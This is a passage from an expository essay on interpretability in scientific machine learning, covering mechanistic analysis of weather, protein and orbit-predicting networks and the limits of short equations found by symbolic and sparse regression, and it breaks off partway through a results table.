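- Its structure belongs to a class the user can reason about, such as weighted sums or functions that only increase.

The textbook author Kevin Murphy wrote in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. Barbiero and colleagues reply that a definition can be universal and still include the user as a variable. That seems right, but the difficulty is then in describing the user, and they take that description as given. For example, nobody has written down the class of functions that a trained physicist can reason about.

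A further paper turns such requirements into a recipe for design. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start from premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and convert them into penalties for training or into parts of the model's architecture. For example, a user who can follow only straight-line relationships needs a model that satisfies

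$$f(c) = \tfrac12\big(f(c+\delta)+f(c-\delta)\big)$$

for every concept value $c$ and shift $\delta$. Straight lines pass this test, while $f(c)=c^2$ misses by $\delta^2$. Once the premises are fixed, Barbiero and colleagues argue, whether a model satisfies them is a mathematical question that requires no experiments with people. User studies are for choosing the premises.

They also call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of design. Their solution adds an unrestricted part $r$ to the interpretable part $F$:

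$$f(z) = F\big(c(z)\big) + r(z).$$

Here $z$ is the full input and $c(z)$ its concepts. Training fits $F$ as if $r$ did not exist, and $r$ then learns whatever $F$ misses. In tests on small language models with 623 concepts, a model that used only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of an ordinary opaque model. Adding an unrestricted part closed most of the gap.

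This may be a good trade-off for a user who wants a controllable system. But for the pendulum, it would put $T_0$ in the interpretable part and the extra 18% in the opaque part, the reverse of what a scientist would want.

### What the user can learn

If the user's beliefs never change, a model counts as less interpretable under a definition based on agreement whenever it captures something the user doesn't already know. The best reply is that users learn. Barbiero and colleagues themselves describe the scientific method as an effective way to observe an unknown function and form hypotheses about $h$ and $\tau$.

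The pendulum user could compute the network's predicted period at a dozen release angles and plot the predictions against the square of the angle. For moderate swings the points lie almost on a straight line, and its slope suggests the formula in the last column of the table, with $\theta_0$ in radians. The extra term reduces the disagreement at 90 degrees to about 2% and keeps it below 1% up to about 74 degrees. The user can check that the effect is real with a string and a stopwatch. They have then learned something true about pendulums from a model that was previously uninterpretable to them, much as chess grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero.

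If the user may take unlimited time to learn, every function becomes interpretable. A useful version of the definition therefore needs to limit the effort, perhaps to the hours or days that Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a scientist. Researchers could then compare models by how long a trained physicist must study each one to predict its outputs well. The user may also lack a concept as well as a formula, like the materials scientists who don't know the key patterns in their metamaterials. The user then has to invent a word for the model's variable because none exists.

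Even a user who learns to predict perfectly may not know why the period grows, because the plot shows only that it does. It grows because the pull of gravity along the arc is proportional to $\sin\theta$, which increases more slowly than $\theta$, so a wide swing gets less of a push back towards the centre than the simple formula assumes. The user needs mechanics to find that out, and the network's predictions don't supply it.

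Rowan and Doostan make a similar complaint about all these definitions, including those of Doshi-Velez and Kim, Rudin, and Murdoch and colleagues. In their reading, each definition requires only an intuitive causal understanding of inputs and outputs, such as knowing that a driverless car braked because of an object on the road. They think this is too little for science, where an interpretation should connect a result to fundamental principles. Their own account also depends on the user, since it assumes the interpreter is a scientist trained in the relevant field. This makes it hard to see how a result could be both interpretable and entirely new.

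Their complaint is fairer to some of these definitions than to others. Murdoch and colleagues come closest to what a scientist needs, at least in their wording about relationships in the data. They would count the network's accuracy at 90 degrees in its favour, whatever the user believed beforehand, and then ask whether anyone had correctly extracted the dependence on the release angle. But they let the audience decide what is relevant, and a clockmaker may be satisfied with the correction of $\theta_0^2/16$ while a physicist will probably want to know where the 16 comes from.

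## Reading the internal computations of scientific models

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the features and computations inside a trained network, which the user who plotted the pendulum network's predictions never looked at. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something, such as a hurricane. According to Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, researchers usually isolate a circuit, the smallest part of the network that produces a behaviour, and then work out which algorithm it carries out. In the pendulum network, they might hope to find a stage that computes $\sin\theta$.

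Researchers who read a scientific model's internal computations might not find the mechanism of the phenomenon it predicts, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Sun and Toneva built networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six designs sort the list, and the other two look for duplicates. Every network was at least 96% accurate. Similarly, a network could compute a pendulum's period in many ways, even though the period grows for one physical reason. So a scientist has to ask when a model's mechanism reveals anything about the phenomenon's mechanism.

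### Three tools

**Probing.** A probe is a small model that tries to read a known quantity from a network's activations, the numbers that its layers produce for a given input. If $h_i$ is the list of activations for case $i$ and $s_i$ is the quantity, a linear probe solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i (w\cdot h_i + b - s_i)^2.$$

Researchers usually report $R^2$, the share of the variation in $s$ that the probe accounts for, with 1 as a perfect score. A high score shows that information about $s$ is present, though the network may not use it.

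**Sparse autoencoders.** Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for meaningful combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations $v$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$v \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j w_j, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } \alpha_j \text{ different from zero.}$$

Each entry $w_j$ is a candidate feature, $\alpha_j$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant offset. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, compare this to sparse equation discovery. In sparse equation discovery the scientist writes the list of candidate terms, whereas here an algorithm learns the dictionary and someone must then work out what its entries mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that entries can also duplicate or absorb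 one another.

**Causal intervention.** Researchers can also change the activations while the network is running and see what happens to the output. To strengthen feature $j$ by a fraction $\gamma$, they replace $v$ with

$$v + \gamma\,\alpha_j w_j.$$

A negative $\gamma$ weakens the feature, and $\gamma=-1$ removes it. If the output changes, the network uses the feature. The feature may still matter even if the output stays the same, because later layers sometimes compensate for the change.

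### A hurricane inside a weather model

DeepMind's weather model GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters. It learned from 40 years of reconstructed global weather, and it forecasts six hours at a time. MacMillan and Ouellette trained sparse autoencoders on the eighth of its 16 processing layers, where each of 40,962 points around the globe has a list of 512 activations. Their main autoencoder represented each list using at most 32 of 4,096 features.

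One feature was active around tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. It detected cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, which means about two misses or false alarms for every correct detection. The best single unit scored only 0.01. A high score is difficult to reach on this task because points without a cyclone outnumbered points with one by about 10,000 to 1.

MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the feature at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. Strengthening the feature produced faster winds and lower pressure, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The storm still followed roughly the same path and died out over land. Only the largest increase, 50%, produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

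They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physics. Around the eye of a real hurricane, the pressure force roughly balances the effects of circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + f v_\theta.$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v_\theta$ is the speed of the wind around the eye, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ depends on the Earth's rotation. Under moderate changes to the feature, wind and pressure changed together and kept this balance. This is good evidence that GraphCast has learned how wind and pressure are related. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the feature itself may not contain the whole relationship, and that later layers may be correcting the forecast.

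Other features are easier to misread. Many followed daily or yearly cycles, but so did features from a copy of GraphCast with random weights, because those cycles are already in the weather data. Some features followed the grid on which GraphCast does its calculations and often had nothing to do with the weather. A scientist could mistake one of these for a pattern in the atmosphere.

The two most interesting features for discovery followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. GraphCast has no ice variable among its inputs or outputs, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from the weather. But they showed only a correlation, and polar temperature would also correlate with sea ice.

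In each case, the researchers recognized the feature because it matched something meteorologists had already named and often catalogued. Finding something new this way would be harder. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that researchers don't agree on what counts as a coherent structure in a flow. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), which applies the same tool to a fast substitute for fluid simulations, notes that features in such models must capture continuously changing fields instead of discrete concepts.

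### Proteins and genes

Results in biology are mixed. Protein language models learn from proteins' amino acid sequences, and several groups, including Elana Simon and James Zou, have trained sparse autoencoders on them. According to a review by Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, some features of one such model, ESM-2, match known binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, and known structural motifs, which are recurring arrangements of the chain, although nobody had labelled these for the autoencoder. This is probably because a binding site restricts which amino acids can appear there, so a model that represents binding sites predicts sequences better.

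The single-cell models Geneformer and scGPT learn from gene activity in individual cells. Posner and colleagues cite a systematic study of the models' attention patterns, which determine how much the network uses information about one gene when it processes another. The patterns followed co-expression (which genes tend to be active together) rather than the causal pathways by which genes regulate one another.

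Suppose gene A switches on both B and C. B and C are then active in the same cells, and each helps to predict the other, so linking them improves a network's predictions. But if a biologist blocks B, C does not change. Someone who correctly identifies the link in the network learns how the network predicts, but would be wrong to conclude that B affects C in the cell. A second study that Posner and colleagues cite is consistent with this example. It found that such models do not yet beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene.

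### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

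To get at the force, they trained the network further on examples of it. They first gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Then they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They took 1,000 of its predictions on other systems and ran a symbolic regression to find a formula for them in terms of the two masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the distance $r$. They did this five times with different samples, which they called galaxies:

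| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same symbolic regression procedure then recovered Newton's law every time, so it could find the law. They concluded that the network extrapolates as if it used a different law for each sample.

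One might object that the test asked for the impossible. A planet much lighter than its star follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true values from each test system in the training data, which is enough to fix the unknown constant. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where each visibly moves the other. The formula was now

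$$F \propto m_1 e^{-r}.$$

Doubling the distance from 10 to 20 divides the force by about 22,000 under this formula, whereas doubling any distance divides it by four under Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network carried over to a new task rather than reading its activations, partly because they doubted that its internal workings would show how it behaves on new data. Their result therefore does not establish what the network computes when it predicts an orbit.

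### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the training set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues probed the released network and recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. They argue that a network that represents positions this poorly cannot work out distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on distance.

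They trained new networks on a simpler problem, with one planet and a sun fixed at the centre. The networks received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with noise added during training so that they would learn to correct small errors. The main experiment varied how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
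| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler might have done, while a network given two positions seems to compute a force, like Newton. The networks with longer histories made better predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

The first row is weaker evidence for Newtonian computation than it looks. For a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet at position $\mathbf r_n$ with acceleration $\mathbf a_n$ satisfies

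$$\mathbf r_{n+1} - 2\mathbf r_n + \mathbf r_{n-1} \approx \mathbf a_n\,\Delta t^2.$$

The acceleration is thus approximately a weighted sum of the two positions that go into the network and the one that comes out. If a network predicts well and keeps its inputs in its activations, a linear probe can recover the force from these three positions, regardless of how the network made its prediction. A better test would be to change the force encoded in the network and check whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly. The experiment also doesn't test how gravity depends on mass, because the sun's mass never varied.

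Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing works only if someone knows what to look for. They chose a history of two positions because they knew that Newton's law involves acceleration. A scientist who didn't know the law could well have chosen the longer history, because it gives better predictions, and would have found ellipses.

Are the ellipses a failure? Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, thinks not. He points out that people predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and that many different models can be equally good at one narrow task. Continuing an ellipse fails for chaotic motion, so he suggests that training on a wider variety of systems might push a network towards Newton's approach. (His networks with long histories had accurate coordinates, so the ellipses may not describe what Vafa and colleagues' original network was doing.)

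In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and added physical structure in other ways. In one version, the network also had to output each planet's angular momentum during training. Its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.14, compared with 1.08 for the plain network (in units based on the Earth-sun distance), though the plain network's error varied greatly between training runs.

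Another version used positions relative to the star and an extra training objective on how the network's activations change over time. After further training on 25 true forces per orbit, it predicted the direction of the force more accurately than the plain network. The average cosine of the angle between predicted and true force was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for the plain network, over 16 cases, all from a single pretraining run. If the angle were the same in every case, it would be about 57 degrees instead of 70. Newtonian gravity points straight at the star, so the predicted directions were still far from correct.

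Forecasts that followed physics more closely were not always more accurate. When Christou and colleagues added the same objective to their most accurate network, its predicted angular momentum drifted less, but its position error more than doubled.

### The model or the world

Posner and colleagues draw a general conclusion from results like these, that "interpretability research is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". Their argument can be put in three steps:

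1. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions and puts no constraint on how a network organizes what it learns.
2. Networks can therefore predict well without containing the mechanisms that produced the data, as the orbit and single-cell studies suggest.
3. No analysis after training can extract a mechanism that the network doesn't contain, so training itself has to encourage explanatory structure.

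I would accept the second step only if it included the word "can". The protein models represent binding sites without having been specially trained to. A failed prediction also doesn't prove that a model lacks a law. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), a study of models that generate video, points out that a law needs a starting state, so a model may produce a wrong video by applying a correct law to a wrong starting state.

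Even a complete success can be about the model. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, summarizes a study of transformers trained on oscillators such as a weight on a spring. If $y$ contains the position and velocity, and $A$ is a table of numbers that depend on the spring's stiffness, the mass and the friction, then the motion obeys $y' = Ay$. The exact solution after a time $\Delta t$ is

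$$y(t+\Delta t) = e^{A\,\Delta t}\,y(t).$$

The study found that the transformers compute this matrix exponential, a standard method in physics, and supported the finding with two correlational and two causal criteria. The method works for any linear system, from springs to electrical circuits, and the physics specific to the spring is in $A$.

Posner and colleagues propose a type of model that they call a mechanistic world model. It would learn a library of reusable mechanisms, each of which specifies how certain types of variable affect one another. A pendulum and a weight on a spring could share a mechanism for friction, and a new system would mostly need new connections between old parts. They write the training objective schematically as

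$$\min\ \Big[\,\Omega_p(\mathcal T,\mathcal M,Z) + \Omega_c(\{S_e\}) + \sum_e \mathcal L_{\text{pred}}(\mathcal T,Z,\mathcal M,S_e)\Big].$$

$Z$ contains the variables, $\mathcal T$ their types (such as position or mass) and $\mathcal M$ the mechanisms. $S_e$ specifies which mechanisms act on which variables in system $e$. The first part penalizes complexity, the second favours mechanisms that many systems share, and the third measures prediction error.

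The sum over systems may matter more than the penalty on complexity. Ruling out the shorter, wrong equation for the solitary wave in shallow water required data from waves of two heights. Liu's suggestion of more varied training follows the same logic. No existing system meets all of Posner and colleagues' requirements, and the methods that come closest are hard to scale up. Posner and colleagues also accept that larger predictive models might develop such structure without being designed for it. A model built to their design could still contain a neat, reusable mechanism that is false, so a scientist would have to test its mechanisms like any other hypothesis.

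### From a feature to a hypothesis

The best case for reading existing models is that the mechanisms found in them can suggest hypotheses about the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes this view and holds that such hypotheses should be tested with evidence from outside the model. The paper offers five principles for identifying the mechanism correctly before that testing, plus a preliminary one about measurement. Most of them come from neuroscience. For example, a zebra finch stops singing properly when researchers briefly silence a certain brain region, but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The brief silencing also disturbs other circuits, so it doesn't show what the region itself does.

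The cyclone feature in GraphCast shows how far one careful study gets:

| Principle | The cyclone feature |
|---|---|
| What researchers find depends on how they measure | A copy with random weights showed which cycles came from the data alone |
| The choice of units, features or circuits is itself a hypothesis | Single units were nearly useless as detectors, and a learned feature was much better |
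| A network may contain information without using it | Changing the feature changes the storm, so GraphCast uses it |
| A part can have an effect without a known role | Still open, since the feature may respond to rotating air in general |
| Knowing the roles of parts does not show how they work together | Still open, since the study did not trace what drives the feature |
| Look for what stays the same under different conditions | Other cyclones responded like Ida, but the study covers only one weather model |

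The sea-ice features have not got past the third principle. A researcher could strengthen one of them during a forecast and see whether the predicted polar air responds as real air does to sea ice. If it did, GraphCast would contain something like a theory of how ice affects the weather. To learn anything about the Arctic itself, meteorologists would then have to compare the theory's predictions with observations from years with unusually little ice.

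This approach needs good hypotheses as well as testable ones. The link between genes B and C is testable, because a biologist can block B and watch C. But the biologist could have got the idea for that experiment from a table of correlations, without a network, and each experiment takes time and money. Orgad and colleagues' demand for comparison with simple alternatives applies here too. A table of correlations could not have shown how the hurricane responded to a changed feature, though the physics this response revealed was already familiar.

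A sparse autoencoder might find features in Liu and colleagues' network with the long history that stay constant along each orbit. Comparing these features with the orbits could suggest to an astronomer who had never heard of Kepler that planets move in ellipses, which the astronomer could confirm with a telescope. To find the force, the astronomer would probably have to search for an equation. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) reports that symbolic regression on the internal representations of networks has recovered force laws, and says that researchers must check any such formula in conditions the search did not use. Vafa and colleagues note that in one of the successful cases, the network already had Newton's laws of motion built into it.

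## Short equations as interpretable models

In equation discovery, a model usually counts as interpretable if it is a compact expression in familiar functions, such as powers, sines and exponentials, of the quantities of interest and their derivatives. This definition depends only on the model's form, not on who will read the expression or what its parts mean.

Rowan and Doostan reviewed 16 works on equation discovery and symbolic regression to see what each means by interpretability. Few of them define the word, so Rowan and Doostan often had to work out the meaning from context. They found three notions:

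| Notion | What it requires | Works that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | A short expression in familiar functions | 16 |
| Readable behaviour | A person can easily see from the expression how it behaves over a wide range of inputs | 8 |
| Physical mechanism | A person knows what the expression means physically | 2 |

They call readable behaviour "transparency", which is unfortunate because Lipton uses that word for an understanding of how a model works. One of the 16 works calls its models "sparse and hence interpretable". Only the work by Massonis and colleagues combines all three notions, by using a library of terms whose physical meaning scientists already know.

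Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-KAN*, describe a network in which each unit has a single function from a list, such as $x^2$ or $\sin x$, after training, so that anyone can write the whole network as a formula. They want the formula to be compact because older networks of this family, which also consist of simple one-variable functions, can be as opaque as any other network when written out in full. They admit that their method doesn't fully solve the problem of extrapolation.

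### The price of a term

Sparse regression turns the preference for short equations into arithmetic. The version that found the dye equation penalizes the size of the coefficients, but the aim is easier to see if the penalty simply counts terms:

$$\min_{\xi}\ \|c_t - \Theta\,\xi\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\xi\|_0.$$

Here $\|\xi\|_0$ is the number of nonzero coefficients, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per term. Suppose the best equations with one, two and three terms have misfits of 100, 10 and 9. Adding the second term reduces the misfit by 90, and adding the third reduces it by 1, so any penalty between 1 and 90 selects the equation with two terms. A penalty of 0.5 would select the equation with three terms, the third of which may be fitting noise.

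Penalizing the size of the coefficients is easier to compute, but the penalty depends on the units. The numerical value of a diffusivity is 10,000 times larger in square centimetres per second than in square metres per second, so researchers usually rescale the columns of the table first.

People who use symbolic regression often don't decide in advance how much more accurate a longer expression must be to justify its length. The algorithm keeps the most accurate expression it has found at each length, where the length counts variables, constants and operations. (A straight line, $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x$, has length five.) The errors of these expressions, plotted against length, form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front. An expression is on the curve if no other is both at least as short and more accurate. Desmond (2025) objects in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum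 description length* that every expression on the curve is "the best" in this sense, and that the rules for picking one have no rigorous justification but can radically change the result.

In practice, the choice of equation can depend on the selection rule. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026) fits equations to a model of how intergalactic hydrogen absorbs light. For eight of the eleven parameters, the most accurate equation was different from the simplest one within 10% of the lowest error. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) selects from equations produced by 25 runs. When several were about equally short and accurate but had differently shaped surfaces, the physicists chose the one that looked most like the output of a neural network, which is itself a black box.

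Desmond's solution is to measure misfit and length in the same unit, information. The best equation is then the one that allows someone to transmit the data in the shortest message:

$$L = -\log \hat{\mathcal L} + k\log n + (\text{cost of the constants}).$$

The likelihood $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is high when the equation fits well, $k$ is the length of the equation, and $n is the number of different symbols in it. This removes the arbitrary penalty, but the length still depends on the vocabulary. For example, $\tan x$ is shorter than $\sin x/\cos x$ only if the vocabulary includes the tangent.

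It also depends on the coordinates. Someone who floats along with the current at speed $v$, and measures position as $y = x - vt$, finds that the dye obeys

$$c_t = D\,c_{yy}$$

instead of $c_t = -v\,c_x + D\,c_{xx}$. The equation has lost a term, but the physics is the same.

### The case for short equations

A short equation allows people to work out what a system will do without simulating it. The Van der Pol oscillator, originally a model of an electrical circuit, obeys

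$$x'' = \mu(1-x^2)\,x' - x, \qquad \mu > 0.$$

When $x$ is between −1 and 1, the first term pushes in the direction of motion, so small swings grow. Outside that range it opposes the motion, so very large swings shrink. A reader can therefore expect the system to settle into a steady oscillation from almost any start. *AutoSINDy* (2026) points out that an analyst can find the equilibria of an equation with four or six operations, test their stability and derive conservation laws. It adds that none of this is practical for a 274-operation model of the same oscillator, even if that model's predictions are acceptable.

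Short equations also have fewer constants to adjust. A polynomial with 200 constants can pass through any 200 measurements exactly, including their errors, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it. An equation with two constants would fail to fit most sets of 200 measurements, so a good fit is a reason to take it seriously.

Kepler, Newton, Maxwell and Einstein all found short laws that cover many cases. In Desmond's example, physicists found parts of the formula for the radiation from a hot body by fitting data, and quantum mechanics explained the formula afterwards.

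Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, build on this record, arguing that scientific explanations usually identify causal mechanisms that are as simple as the data allow. They write that this principle has been the gold standard in physics for 2,000 years and that a few decades of AI research are unlikely to overturn it. They expect parsimonious models to be easier to interpret and to generalize better, because such models keep the main mechanisms and leave out the noise. They would even give up some accuracy for simplicity. For example, Galileo's law of constant acceleration ignores air resistance, but it captured a principle to which physicists could later add that effect. They also credit sparse regression with producing entirely new, interpretable models of turbulence, plasmas and other systems.

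Posner and colleagues agree that parsimony is indispensable but are less impressed by the results so far, since most successes in equation discovery are rediscoveries of known laws. The historical record is also selective, because people mostly remember the short laws that worked. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the sun roughly follow $0.4 + 0.3\cdot 2^n$, in units of the Earth's distance. The formula also worked for Uranus, which was discovered later, but it gives 38.8 for Neptune, whose actual distance is 30.1.

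### A beam and an exam

Rowan and Doostan's bending beam shows how much of the reading of a short equation comes from outside it. With numbers for the coefficients, the fit of the movement $u$ to the force $F$ is

$$u = 2F - 0.1F^2.$$

The movement is greatest at $F = 10$, where $u = 10$, and returns to zero at $F = 20$. At $F = 25$ the beam would bend 12.5 units against the push. Anyone can get these numbers from the formula with school algebra, but recognizing that they are absurd takes some knowledge of beams.

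Now let $F$ be the hours someone studies for a test and $u$ their score relative to the average. The formula is just as short and still peaks at $F = 10$. Students who study longer may be exhausted, or the weakest students may study most. Or the peak might be an accident of the fit because nobody in the data studied for more than eight hours. We can't tell from the formula which explanation is right, and it is hard to say what either term stands for.

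An engineer would recognize $2F$ as ordinary elastic bending and might take the other term for the stiffening of a beam that is already strongly bent. Rowan and Doostan comment that this mainly shows the engineer how much they already knew. The engineer should also be suspicious of the formula. A uniform straight beam bends equally far in both directions, but the formula gives a movement of −30 for a force of −10, three times as large as for +10. The $F^2$ term breaks the symmetry, which a term proportional to $F^3$ would preserve.

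Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* that sparse equations can violate symmetries and conservation laws. Of the 36 works on equation discovery they examined, 27 measure the accuracy of the predicted solutions, but only four check whether the equation is physically consistent. In their own experiments, rankings based on accuracy or on similarity to the true equation could reverse completely when they tested extrapolation or physical properties instead.

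### An unfamiliar term and a familiar energy

Rowan and Doostan also argue that the shorter of two equations can be the less interpretable one. They imagine that sparse regression on the concentration of some substance returns

$$c_t = -\lambda_1 c_x + \lambda_2 c_{xx} + \lambda_3 c - \lambda_4\,|c_x|\,c,$$

with all four coefficients positive, and that it predicts new data well. The first three terms on the right are advection, diffusion and a reaction that produces more of the substance. The last is short, but nobody recognizes it. One might reply that it is probably unphysical and should go. Rowan and Doostan answer that if scientists must know beforehand which terms are meaningful, they can't discover anything.

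They compare this with a formula that Fuhg and colleagues obtained from a sparse neural network. It gives the energy stored in a unit volume of a stretchy material:

$$\begin{aligned}\hat\Psi = {}& 0.398J - 6.686 + 3.095\log\Big(1 + (1+e^{-1.356I_2})^{1.314}\\ &\times(1+e^{0.755I_1})^{0.515}\,(1+e^{0.135I_1-0.319I_2-0.329J})^{1.874}\Big).\end{aligned}$$

$J$ is the volume relative to the unstretched volume, and $I_1$ and $I_2$ are two measures of stretch that both equal 3 when the material is at rest. Fuhg and colleagues called the formula interpretable because it is sparse. It is much shorter than an ordinary network, but hardly anyone could explain what the exponent 1.874 is for.

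Yet an engineer knows what the formula as a whole represents and can use that knowledge to check it. An unstretched material should store no energy, and with $J=1$ and $I_1=I_2=3$ the formula gives −0.005, which is close enough. Stretching the material to twice its length at constant volume should take energy, and with $I_1=5$ and $I_2=4.25$ the formula gives 1.8. An engineer could run the same checks on a network with a million weights. Rowan and Doostan accordingly say the energy would be interpretable even as an unrestricted neural network. Vinuesa and colleagues, although they defend parsimony, say much the same about any model whose purpose is tied to a well-defined physical concept.

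The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Rowan and Doostan judge the energy formula as a whole and the transport equation term by term. The transport equation as a whole also has a known role, since it gives the rate of change of the concentration. And the energy got its meaning from engineers who decided what to fit before they had a formula. But this supports Rowan and Doostan's main point, because the meaning doesn't come from the length of the expression in either case.

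Sometimes the penalty on length removes the very part that an expert would look for. In a standard test problem for regression, the true formula is

$$\sqrt{x_0^2 + \Big(x_1x_2 - \frac{1}{x_1x_3}\Big)^2},$$

which is the impedance of a circuit with resistance $x_0$, frequency $x_1$, inductance $x_2$ and capacitance $x_3$. In *Evolving Explanations* (2026), symbolic regression consistently returned $x_1x_2$. That is easy to explain and fits the data fairly well, but the resistor and the capacitor have disappeared, and with them the circuit's resonance.

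### Several short equations for the same data

A further difficulty is that the data may support many short equations. For small forces, the formula $u = 2F/(1+0.05F)$ is almost the same as the quadratic fit to the beam, and it also has two constants:

| Force $F$ | $2F - 0.1F^2$ | $2F/(1+0.05F)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 7.50 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 0 | 20.0 |

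Someone who measured only up to a force of 2, with errors of a few per cent, could not choose between them.

Cosmologists have met this problem with real data. The standard theory relates the expansion rate of the universe, $H$, to the redshift $z$, which measures how much light has stretched on its way to us:

$$H^2 = H_0^2\big(\Omega_\Lambda + \Omega_m(1+z)^3\big).$$

$H_0$ is today's rate, and the other two constants give the shares of dark energy and matter. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, tried all 5.2 million functions they could build from a few operations up to a fixed length. About 40 described the data more economically than the standard equation. For 32 measurements based on ageing galaxies, the winner was

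$$H^2 = \theta\,(1+z)^2,$$

which Desmond's criterion makes about 1,240 times as probable as the standard equation. This is more than a tidier version of the same theory. Since $1+z$ is inversely proportional to the size of the universe, it implies that the universe expands at a constant speed, without matter to slow it down or dark energy to speed it up. For 1,590 supernovae the winner was $\theta(1+z)^{1+z}$, which has no obvious physical meaning at all.

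Desmond doesn't conclude that the standard theory is wrong. The rival functions behave similarly over the limited range of the data, and when data are few or poor, the penalty on length dominates. The same method gave an even stranger result for inflation, a brief, rapid expansion of the early universe supposedly driven by a field $\phi$. Only three measured numbers constrain the field's energy, and the preferred formula for it was $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp\phi)))$. Desmond therefore also tried a penalty learned from published theories, which favours combinations of symbols that physicists have used before. With such a penalty, $\sin x_1 + \sin x_2$ can score better than $\sin(\sin(x_1+x_2))$, which has the same symbols and length but rarely occurs in physics.

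How much data would it take to settle on one equation? Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, start from the average squared difference between two candidate equations $f$ and $g$ over the states $x_n$ that the system actually visits:

$$D = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \|f(x_n)-g(x_n)\|^2.$$

The smaller $D$ is, the more measurements it takes to tell the candidates apart. If it is zero, no method can do so with any amount of data of that kind. For example, a planet on a circular orbit of radius $R$ fits two laws exactly:

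$$\mathbf a = -\frac{\Gamma}{r^3}\,\mathbf r \quad\text{(gravity)}, \qquad \mathbf a = -\frac{\Gamma}{R^3}\,\mathbf r \quad\text{(a spring)}.$$

Here $\mathbf r$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $r$ is its distance, $\mathbf a$ is its acceleration, and $\Gamma$ is a constant. On the circle, $r = R$, so the laws agree. At twice the distance, gravity would be a quarter as strong and the spring force twice as strong. The spring law is also shorter because its coefficient is a number, so choosing the sparser equation would give the wrong law.

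Gallo and colleagues tested this with a three-variable model of the atmosphere. By changing one constant, they could make it come to rest, repeat a cycle or behave chaotically while its equations kept the same form. They scored the recovered equations from 0 to 1 for correct terms and coefficients. Where the table has two numbers, the first is for sparse regression and the second for symbolic regression:

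| Behaviour of the system | Score with true and false terms available | Score with only true terms available |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0.25 or less | 0 and 0.49 |
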